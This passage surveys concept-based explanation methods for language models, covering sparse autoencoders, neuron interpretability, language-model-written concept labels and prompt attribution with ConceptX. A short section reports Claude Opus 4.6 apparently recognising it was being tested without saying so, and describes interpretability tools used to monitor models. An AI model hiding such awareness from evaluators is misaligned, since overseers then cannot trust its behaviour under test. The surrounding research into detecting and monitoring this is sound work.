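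For importance, the method uses total Sobol indices, as *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains in a chapter on COCKATIEL. The analyst varies the amounts of all concepts at random and records the output $Y$. The index of concept $i$ is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

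The made-up scores from the Shapley example can also illustrate Sobol indices: 0.2 with neither food nor ambiance, 0.6 with food alone, 0.3 with ambiance alone and 1.0 with both. If all four cases are equally likely, the variance of the output is 0.0969. Changing food while ambiance is fixed gives an average variance of 0.0813, which is 84% of the total, so the index of food is 0.84. The index of ambiance is 0.22. The two add up to more than 1 because the part of the variance that depends on the combination counts in full for both concepts, whereas Shapley values split the joint effect. Sobol indices also have no sign, so they don't show whether a concept raised or lowered the rating. Finally, COCKATIEL measures how much each piece of the text contributes to a concept, to highlight it for the reader.

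*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) treats a concept as a group of words in context instead of a direction. The method records the hidden state of every word occurrence in a body of text and puts each occurrence in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread, until it reaches a chosen number. Because the hidden states reflect context, "cold" in "cold soup" and "cold" in "a cold welcome" can end up in different clusters. Zhao and colleagues cite this work for the finding that BERT's earlier layers hold more lexical information. They saw a similar pattern with HI-Concept, where early layers gave concepts made up only of nouns or only of adjectives, while most concepts in later layers corresponded to one class.

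The clusters show what a model treats as similar, but the procedure doesn't connect them to the model's outputs. LACOAT (latent concept attribution), a later method by some of the same researchers, makes that connection for single predictions. It uses word attribution to pick the words that mattered most, assigns their hidden states to clusters, and has a language model summarise what the words in those clusters share. For the lobster review, "rude" might lead to a cluster with "surly" and "dismissive", which is more informative than a highlighted word. The explanation still depends on the word scores that selected "rude", so it shares their weaknesses.

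### Using a language model to steer the search

None of these methods checks during the search whether anyone could understand the concepts. Sun, Wang and colleagues add such a check in ECO-Concept (*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, 2025). They train a new classifier that finds its own concepts and predicts from them, so the method explains that classifier rather than giving a post-hoc explanation of one already in use.

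ECO-Concept begins with 20 random vectors, each of which will become a concept. It divides each word of a text among the concepts, with most of the word going to one or a few of them. A concept's score for the text is the sum of its shares over all words, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the 20 scores. During this first stage, the training objective rewards accurate predictions, concepts that pick out similar material in different texts, and concepts that differ from one another.

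In the second stage, GPT-4o receives ten texts in which a concept is strongest, along with the concept's share of each word, and either summarises what the texts have in common or reports no relation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses only the summary to mark matching words in other texts. Training reduces the difference between these marks and the concept's actual shares, with more weight on the concepts that matter most to the predictions. If GPT-4o found no relation, the target is zero everywhere, which pushes the concept out of use. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

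The extra requirement did not make the classifier less accurate. On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, ECO-Concept predicted the star rating correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same text encoder. However, only 12 of ECO-Concept's 20 concepts (60%) had an identifiable meaning on these reviews, though this was more than the 50% for COCKATIEL, 45% for ProtoTEx (which compares texts with typical training examples) and 25% for ConceptSHAP.

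These percentages come from a language model, and ECO-Concept used one as its judge during training, so the tests with people are more informative. In one test, participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that didn't belong to the same concept. With ECO-Concept, they succeeded 76.7% of the time on restaurant reviews and between 70% and 90% on all seven data sets, where guessing would give 25%. Success rates with COCKATIEL ranged from 63% to 85%. Participants also rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, and ECO-Concept had the highest average on all four in every data set. Other participants rated how much they agreed with the judge model's summaries, averaging between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5, and they agreed about as much with its highlighting. But they were reacting to finished summaries, which is easier than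 writing their own and comparing.

Simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation, is a harder test. Sun and colleagues measured it with 24 participants, 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation, then saw one method's explanation, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence.

| Explanation | Accuracy, beer | Confidence, beer | Accuracy, news | Confidence, news |
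|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

ECO-Concept's explanations raised participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output by about 17 percentage points on beer reviews and 16 on news, compared with no explanation. Its lead over COCKATIEL is much less certain. Each score rests on 60 answers, three for each of 20 texts, and the lead is one answer on beer reviews and two on news. The gain over no explanation may also come partly from how the explanations were presented. They showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so a participant could predict the output by checking which class had the larger contributions, without understanding the concepts.

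### Sparse autoencoders

Four or twenty concepts may be enough for a classifier that sorts reviews, but a text generator deals with far more subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its hidden states by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover those directions.

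An analyst trains it on the hidden states of one layer. The first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state $a$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of directions $d_j$:

$$a \approx \hat{a} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

so the rebuilt hidden state should be close to the original while the total of the weights stays small. Other versions limit how many weights may differ from zero. Researchers call each direction with its weight a feature. In a made-up example, the hidden state for "rude" in the lobster review might be 3.1 times a feature for complaints about staff, plus 1.2 times a feature for contrasts after "but", plus a small error.

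In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used settings typical of the field. They trained autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using the hidden states at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each hidden state has 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoders had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at once in most of their comparisons. Like the clusters, the features describe hidden states without reference to any particular output. To explain an output, the analyst still has to test how removing or changing a feature affects it.

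### How much depends on chance

The result of such a search can depend on the random numbers it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values. For one layer of the model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds. The other 70% aren't necessarily wrong, because two runs could each find part of a larger set or divide related concepts differently. But an analyst who reports that a feature for complaints about staff drove an output can't assume that a colleague's autoencoder has that feature.

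In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions and tried to recover them with four kinds of sparse autoencoder. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds accounted for about 67% of the variance in the hidden states but found almost none of the directions (one found three). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as the researchers expect in practice, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in this case, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

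They then returned to real models and compared trained autoencoders with versions that could barely learn their directions. In the best of these restricted versions, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of hidden states accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts where a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
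| How well one feature detects a labelled concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" is a loose description, since a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees under the rule. With fixed random directions, the first measure fell to 0.58 and the last to about 0.6. Detection of labelled concepts still held up, with a score of 0.70 at one setting, the same as for the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues note that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

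Defenders had already responded to a related finding, that sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features even for a language model with random weights. A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who accepted the result but thought that the automated scoring explained part of it. Features that respond to a single token exist even in a random model and are the easiest to describe, so a high average score may hide a lack of more abstract features. This argument applies to some extent to the description scores in the table, but less to the other measures, which don't involve descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues also found abstract features in their restricted versions, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

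The measures are also in doubt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the field's standard set of tests and concluded that two should not be used and that the others are noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers assume. Neither of the rejected tests is in the table, but if the remaining ones are poor at telling autoencoders apart, both a tie with a near-random version and the high scores of the past are weaker evidence about how well sparse autoencoders work.

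### The dispute over single neurons

One way to avoid depending on a random seed is to use parts the model already has, such as its neurons. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each one computes a number and adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to it. Everyone who studies the same model finds the same neurons. The usual objection is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

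In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, had helped to establish the earlier view. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and also argues that many neurons that respond to a mixture of things make sense given how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on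 how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provided more systematic evidence. It studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

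In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its effect is easy to describe, but the neuron does not represent a concept if a concept must be an idea more general than a word. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

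Other researchers are unconvinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, since someone could describe most neurons individually and still not know how they work together.

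The number of neurons is a more practical problem for explanations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model rated a restaurant poorly. Someone would still have to group the neurons into concepts such as food and service, and people could again dispute the choice of groups.

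## Naming and checking the concepts that machines find

A search of a model's hidden states produces groups of words or lists of numbers, which someone must interpret before they can explain anything. If a classifier's rating of a restaurant review depends on "cluster 417", the restaurant's owner needs to know that the cluster consists of complaints about waiters. But a reasonable-sounding name can hide that a group makes no sense. A hypothetical cluster of "cold", "slow", "bill" and "Tuesday" might be named "negative dining experience", which doesn't fit "Tuesday" and may have nothing to do with why the model treats these words alike. Someone therefore has to check whether the members of a group have anything in common, and then whether the name describes what they share.

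### People as annotators

Dalvi and colleagues had people check and name the word groups they found in BERT. They sorted about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles into 1,000 groups per layer, and three annotators examined a random 279 groups from the last layer. The annotators saw the words in their sentences and decided whether each group was meaningful, for example because its words shared a subject, grammatical form or spelling. If it was, they chose a label from a list or added a new one. They also judged whether neighbouring groups made sense together, as when US rock bands and UK rock bands combine into rock bands.

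The annotators found 243 of the 279 groups (87.1%) meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_c}{1 - P_c}.$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $P_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.61 for whether a group was meaningful and 0.64 for whether neighbours belonged together. As a rough guide, if every annotator called 87% of groups meaningful, two of them would agree 77% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed about 91% of the time.

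Many of the 174 labels were finer than the categories linguists normally use. One group contained percentages written as decimals and another contained amounts of money written as decimals, while standard part-of-speech tags put both under "cardinal number". Only 30% of all 1,000 groups matched a single part-of-speech tag, even though a match required only that at least 90% of a group's words have that tag. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) presents an annotation tool that suggests labels from such categories. This saves time, but a person still has to name the groups that the categories don't fit.

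The match can be much closer if the model's task is to predict the categories. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that in three models used for tagging, 83–87% of last-layer groups matched one part-of-speech tag. For sentiment, 67–95% of the groups in four models contained only positive or only negative sentences. These groups are easy to label, but a restaurant owner could not learn what customers liked from the label "positive".

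A group's name can also affect whether readers notice a problem. Dalvi and colleagues found a group that combined "moms", "granny" and "aunt" with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that made no reference to anyone's gender. The researchers called the group "feminine roles" and treated it as a sign of bias. An annotator could have called it "home and family", which also describes the words fairly well, but readers would then have been less likely to notice that the model associates these jobs with women.

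### Language models as annotators

Human annotation is too slow for thousands of groups, so researchers now often use a language model to label them. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, compared ChatGPT's labels with the human labels for BERT. Of ChatGPT's labels, 90.7% were acceptable, and 75.1% of the acceptable ones were accurate, or about 68% of all its labels. In 75.5% of cases, ChatGPT's label was at least as good as the human one.

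ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 groups that people had found uninterpretable. It may have detected something the annotators missed, since Dalvi and colleagues say BERT could learn relations that people fail to recognise. But a language model will usually produce a name when prompted for one, so a name is weak evidence that the group is coherent.

Language models can also describe parts of a model that don't come with a list of words. In the most common method, an analyst collects the text fragments on which a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature is most active and asks a language model what the fragments have in common. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 this way in 2023 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. One method for attention heads, which pass information between tokens, uses the head's weights instead of example texts. It can show, for instance, that a head maps countries to their capitals.

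*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that the descriptions these methods produce are often too broad, and that they change with the prompt and with the language model that writes them. A feature may also represent different things at different levels of activity, which a single description based on the examples that activate it most strongly would miss. Some newer methods therefore allow several descriptions per feature. The survey also raises the possibility that language models are better at describing simple categories, such as names of cities, than abstract or grammatical relations, but leaves this question to future research.

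### Measuring the quality of a description

The survey divides the measures into five families. The examples in the table are made up, for a feature described as "complaints about staff".

| Family | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a language model can predict the feature's activity from the description | It predicts high activity on "rude" |
| Input-based | Whether the feature responds to matching texts and not to others | It is active on "our waiter ignored us" but not on "the soup was cold" |
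| Output-based | Whether changing the feature has the effect that the description implies | Turning it up makes a chatbot mention rude waiters |
| Semantic similarity | Whether the description is close in meaning to a known correct label | The correct label is "poor service" |
| Human evaluation | Whether people find the description correct, clear or useful | People compare it with the most active passages |

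In the original form of simulation, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Suppose the feature's activity on "lobster", "but", "rude" and "waiter" is 0, 1, 8 and 3, and a language model given only the description predicts 0, 0, 6 and 6. The correlation is 0.81, even though the prediction for "waiter" is twice the true value. In the OpenAI study, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. A low score is hard to interpret because the description could be wrong, the neuron could have no simple description, or the simulating model could be bad at predicting numbers.

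Other tests require only a prediction of whether a given passage would activate the feature. This is easier, and the difficulty depends on the comparison passages. If a feature responds to complaints of every kind, the description "complaints about staff" is too narrow, but a test that compares complaints about staff with random text would not detect the error. The test would need to include other complaints, such as complaints about food. Tigges and colleagues used random text to test their neuron descriptions, but they also ran other tests, including simulation.

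According to the survey, output-based tests are the most rigorous because they check how a feature affects the model's output. The neuron that promotes the word "John" does so on two unrelated subjects. Listing those subjects would not explain why a model wrote "John", but describing the neuron's effect would.

Most of these measures rely on a judge model or a simulating model, which is itself hard to understand. Tests with people are less common in this field than in related areas of language research. The survey suggests this is because labelling features with mixed meanings is expensive and ambiguous, and because researchers have mainly written explanations for other experts.

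### How Atlas produced its labels

Atlas, a concept library that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built to train their own language model, shows how extensively machines can label concepts. Its concepts come from clusters of descriptions of texts rather than of hidden states, but these clusters also need names. The table gives the approximate number of items left after each step.

| Step | Result |
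|---|---|
| Divide 6.6 million documents into short passages (chunks) | 44 million chunks |
| Have a language model tag each chunk with words and phrases | 500 million tags, 14 million of them unique |
| Cluster tags with similar meanings | 80,000 clusters |
| Remove incoherent clusters | 63,000 clusters |
| Name the clusters and merge near-duplicates | 33,606 concepts |
| Add 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic groups and 8 for topics related to AI alignment | 33,732 labels |

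Madsen and colleagues also give 33,732 as the size of the library of content concepts alone, but their breakdown adds up to that number only if it includes the 126 extra labels.

For a restaurant review, the tags might include "rude waiter", "slow service" and "ignored by staff", which would probably end up in one cluster. To find incoherent clusters, a language model rated the coherence of sets of ten tags from 1 to 10. A cluster had to score at least 9 for tags from its centre, 8 for tags from random positions and 7 for tags from its edge. About 17,000 clusters, roughly one in five, failed. Without this check, each of them could have received a fluent name. A language model then wrote a short label and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, based on 50 to 100 of its tags.

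Madsen and colleagues checked the results by having a judge model rate how relevant each concept was to the chunk it came from, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over 12.2 million concept-chunk pairs was 3.50, and 98.0% of the pairs scored at least 2, the threshold they set for success. This is a low bar, because the judge's instructions define 2 as "weakly present" or only tangentially related. The researchers chose it deliberately, since they would rather include a minor concept than miss it.

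The same model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote the tags, scored the clusters, named them and judged the results. If it tends to misread a certain kind of text, it may also approve the resulting mistakes. People who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did, so its judging doesn't seem too generous overall. But even similar averages would not rule out such mistakes on particular subjects.

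The training data contained about 11 billion chunks, so Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model to assign the library's labels to all of them. On chunks it had not seen, its labels had an average relevance of 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived from the original tags. Their language model therefore learned from labels that were somewhat less accurate than the library itself.

### The human test of Atlas

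Madsen and colleagues recognised that a judge model might approve a name that no person would have thought of, so they also ran a study with people in two phases. Participants in both phases saw lists of words that were characteristic of a concept. The researchers ranked each word $w$ by its lift for concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

which is how much more common the word is in chunks with that concept than in all chunks. They left out very rare words. In a made-up example, if "waiter" appears in 4% of the chunks about restaurant service but only 0.1% of all chunks, its lift is 40.

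In the first phase, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names, and gave 303 responses, each with a name for the list and a rating from 1 to 5 for how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Annotators rated the words coherent (4 or 5) in 55% of responses, borderline (3) in 27% and incoherent or noisy (1 or 2) in 17%. For 53% of the concepts, all annotators agreed on whether the list was coherent.

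In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The options normally included the Atlas label, two human labels from the first phase and, as distractors, the names of two related concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
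| Atlas label | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human label | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler, used when a human label was missing | 1.62 | 8 |

The annotators could tell good names from near misses. They gave 79% of Atlas labels a 4 or 5, compared with 63% of human labels, and in direct comparisons the Atlas label had a 62% chance of beating a human one (95% confidence interval 58–66%). Atlas labels outscored human labels by 0.52 points on coherent word lists but by only 0.22 points on incoherent ones. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model was naming real patterns, since a model that merely wrote appealing names should have had the same lead on both.

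The result supports the claim that, on average, Atlas labels describe such word lists at least as well as quick labels by people. It doesn't show that people are worse at naming concepts in general, because the human labellers saw only a list of words, often from a technical field they may not have known, while the language model was given dozens of tags for the cluster.

The sample is also too small to show how many labels in the library are bad. Even if all 34 names had been good, a random sample of that size could not rule out a failure rate of about 8%, or 2,800 concepts. The first-phase sample was also not proportional to the library. It included ten concepts from science, which makes up 38% of the library, and ten from each of eight smaller subject areas. Most of the second-phase ratings were of 20 concepts that all eight annotators rated. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as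 a pilot that tests the labelling procedure and recommend further checks for particular subjects.

A more basic limit is that the word lists describe texts, not the language model's computations. A name can fit the words in chunks about restaurant service perfectly even if the variable that the model learns for this concept responds to any complaint. Madsen and colleagues therefore have a judge model compare each concept's name with the tokens that its vector makes more likely. They cite the human study to support this measure, but that study tested names written by a language model, not scores given by one. To show that a judge model can replace people, a study would need to have both rate the same names and tokens.

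### Concepts missing from the human list

Even well-named concepts can give a distorted picture if the list leaves out something the model represents. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this. They compare two known concepts, A and B, with a direction U that a sparse autoencoder has found, and calculate a similarity $s$ for each pair. The three are "frustrated" if

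$$\operatorname{sign}(s_{AB}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(s_{AU}\, s_{BU}).$$

Suppose A is praise and B is complaint. Reviews with much of one usually have little of the other, so the similarity between praise and complaint might be −0.3. But emphatic reviewers express both more strongly, so each might have a similarity of 0.5 with emphasis. The product of 0.5 and 0.5 is positive while −0.3 is negative, so this set of concepts is frustrated. If "emphasis" isn't on the list, some of its influence may end up in the scores for praise and complaint.

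Parisini and colleagues tested the idea on 28,000 news headlines labeled for sarcasm. A sentiment classifier scored each headline for positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity. The researchers trained one concept-based classifier on the first two concepts and another on all three. Frustration between positive and negative sentiment was lower when intensity was included (p = 0.0488). They found this difference only with a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the sarcasm prediction, not with ordinary similarity.

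The evidence from text is thin because it comes from one data set, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues describe frustration as a contradiction, which is too strong, because three quantities can have pairwise similarities of −0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 without inconsistency. The pattern is better understood as a hint that a concept may be missing. Researchers still have to name the concept themselves, and in this experiment they knew in advance that it was intensity.

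### Turning hidden states into words and sentences

Some recent methods translate hidden states directly into language, without a list of concepts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses derivatives averaged over many token positions to translate a hidden state from a middle layer into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that calculates separate averages for clusters of similar hidden states and gives little weight to clusters with poor results. In their preliminary tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The reader still has to interpret the tokens, since "waiter" and "angry" could mean that the reviewer was angry with the waiter or the other way round.

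Sentences can express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first turns a hidden state $a$ into a text $t$, and the second turns the text back into a hidden state $\hat{a}$:

$$a \rightarrow t \rightarrow \hat{a}.$$

Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) aims to make $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible. The text plays the same role as the list of feature weights in a sparse autoencoder, except that people can read it without first naming the features. A made-up example for the lobster review is "the writer liked the meal but is annoyed with the staff, and a mixed rating is coming".

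The training doesn't reward texts for being true or easy to understand. It would barely penalize a false statement that has little effect on the reconstruction, and the second copy might use a phrase in a way a human reader wouldn't expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the texts became more informative during training in all three models they tested. For example, the texts mentioned a user's gender or occupation when a model could infer it from the conversation.

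They also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so in its answer. No one had to put "suspects a test" on a list of concepts beforehand. Because the texts can be wrong, the researchers checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators with access to the texts were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

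In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work with practical safety benefits within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to help monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

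## Attributing a response to concepts in the prompt

Searching a model's hidden states for concepts requires access to them, which companies that sell chatbots usually don't give. An outsider can still change a prompt and see how the response changes. If the model is a classifier, the analyst only has to compare probabilities. But two responses from a text generator can share few words and still mean the same thing, so the analyst also needs a way to measure how similar they are.

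### How ConceptX scores a prompt

Amara and colleagues built a method for this called ConceptX, which is unrelated to the annotation tool of the same name. It first picks out the content words of the prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of general knowledge with over 8 million entries and 21 million links. Words with more links count as richer in meaning. An analyst can keep only the richest words, but ConceptX typically keeps them all. In the lobster review, it keeps "excellent", "lobster", "decor", "rude" and "waiter".

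ConceptX then forms every subset of these words that lacks exactly one word, plus a random sample of other subsets. For each subset, it leaves the function words in place and treats the missing content words in one of three ways. The table shows made-up results when "lobster" and "rude" are missing.

| Treatment of missing words | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Delete them | Excellent and decor, but waiter |
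| Replace them with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini | Excellent item and decor, but usual waiter |
| Replace them with antonyms from ConceptNet, or with random words if it has none | Excellent Tuesday and decor, but polite waiter |

The model responds to each version of the prompt. A small embedding model turns each response and a target text into vectors of 384 numbers, and ConceptX compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A word's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes that word minus the average when it doesn't.

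ConceptX adapts *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), a word-level method introduced a year earlier. TokenSHAP samples and averages in the same way, but it scores every token, always deletes the tokens left out of a sample, and in its original form measures similarity by the words two responses share. Amara and colleagues also ran it with embeddings as the similarity measure when they compared it with ConceptX.

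### What the averages estimate

Amara and colleagues describe their sampling as a practical way to estimate the Shapley value. According to the pseudocode in their appendix, the score of word $i$ before a final rescaling is

$$\phi_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{S \ni i} v(S) - \operatorname*{mean}_{S \not\ni i} v(S),$$

where $v(S)$ is the similarity to the target when the words in $S$ are present. With randomly sampled subsets, this is an estimate of a related quantity, the Banzhaf value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced this way of estimating it, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) states the same formula. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group of other words that word $i$ could join, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every group size. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) writes the Shapley value for $n$ words as

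$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Bigl(\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s,\ S \ni i} v(S) - \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s-1,\ S \not\ni i} v(S)\Bigr).$$

The averages here are separate for each size, whereas ConceptX pools all sizes.

Suppose a prompt has three content words, and the similarity is 1.0 if all three are present and 0.4 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.2, so together they account for the whole rise of 0.6. With the ConceptX formula and all eight subsets, the average similarity is 0.55 with a given word and 0.40 without it. Each word therefore scores 0.15, and the scores add up to only 0.45. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the full change.

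ConceptX also gives more weight to the subsets that lack one word than random sampling would. If the budget is too small for any others, ConceptX uses only these, and every word in the example scores 0, because removing any one of them has the same effect. The scores then show only whether a word matters more than the others in the prompt. All of this makes little difference for finding the most important word, which is mostly what Amara and colleagues use the scores for, but it means the scores can't be read as shares of the response.

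Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that even true Shapley scores may not add up for a chatbot. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same subset can produce different responses at different points in the calculation. Storing one response per subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but it also makes the model look more predictable than it is. Amara and colleagues avoid the randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next token.

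### Three targets, three questions

Suppose that a chatbot replies to the lobster review by thanking the customer for the praise and apologising for the waiter. If the target is this original response, ConceptX estimates which words influenced the reply as a whole, so both "excellent" and "rude" could score highly. If the target is a reference text, such as "We are sorry about the service", ConceptX estimates which words moved the reply towards that text, and "excellent" might score below zero. The target can also be an aspect, which is a word or short phrase such as "apology". An aspect requires the least preparation, but a response can be close to the word "apology" because it discusses apologies, even if it doesn't make one.

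### Tests of ConceptX

Amara and colleagues first tested ConceptX on short prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, with Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They kept the highest-scoring words of each prompt, replaced the rest with dots, and measured how similar the new response was to the original. ConceptX matched TokenSHAP when up to half of the words remained and did better when more remained. They attribute this to ConceptX having restored all the content words by that point, while TokenSHAP still lacks some. If so, much of the gain comes from putting content words first rather than from the scores. A baseline that put content words first in random order would have helped test this, but the study's random baseline ranked all tokens.

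The same problem affects the second test. GenderBias is a set of 240 prompts that Amara and colleagues created, such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." The method should identify the gender word as a cause of a stereotypical answer. On all three models, ConceptX ranked this word first or second in more than half of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for TokenSHAP. But the example has only four content words, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half of the time. With seven content words, the chance would still be 29%.

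A comparison between versions of ConceptX is more convincing, because they all score the same words. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the aspect "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response. But a response can move towards the word "woman" without being stereotypical. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that not every response in the test is strongly biased, and a faithful method should give the gender word a low score when the response is unbiased.

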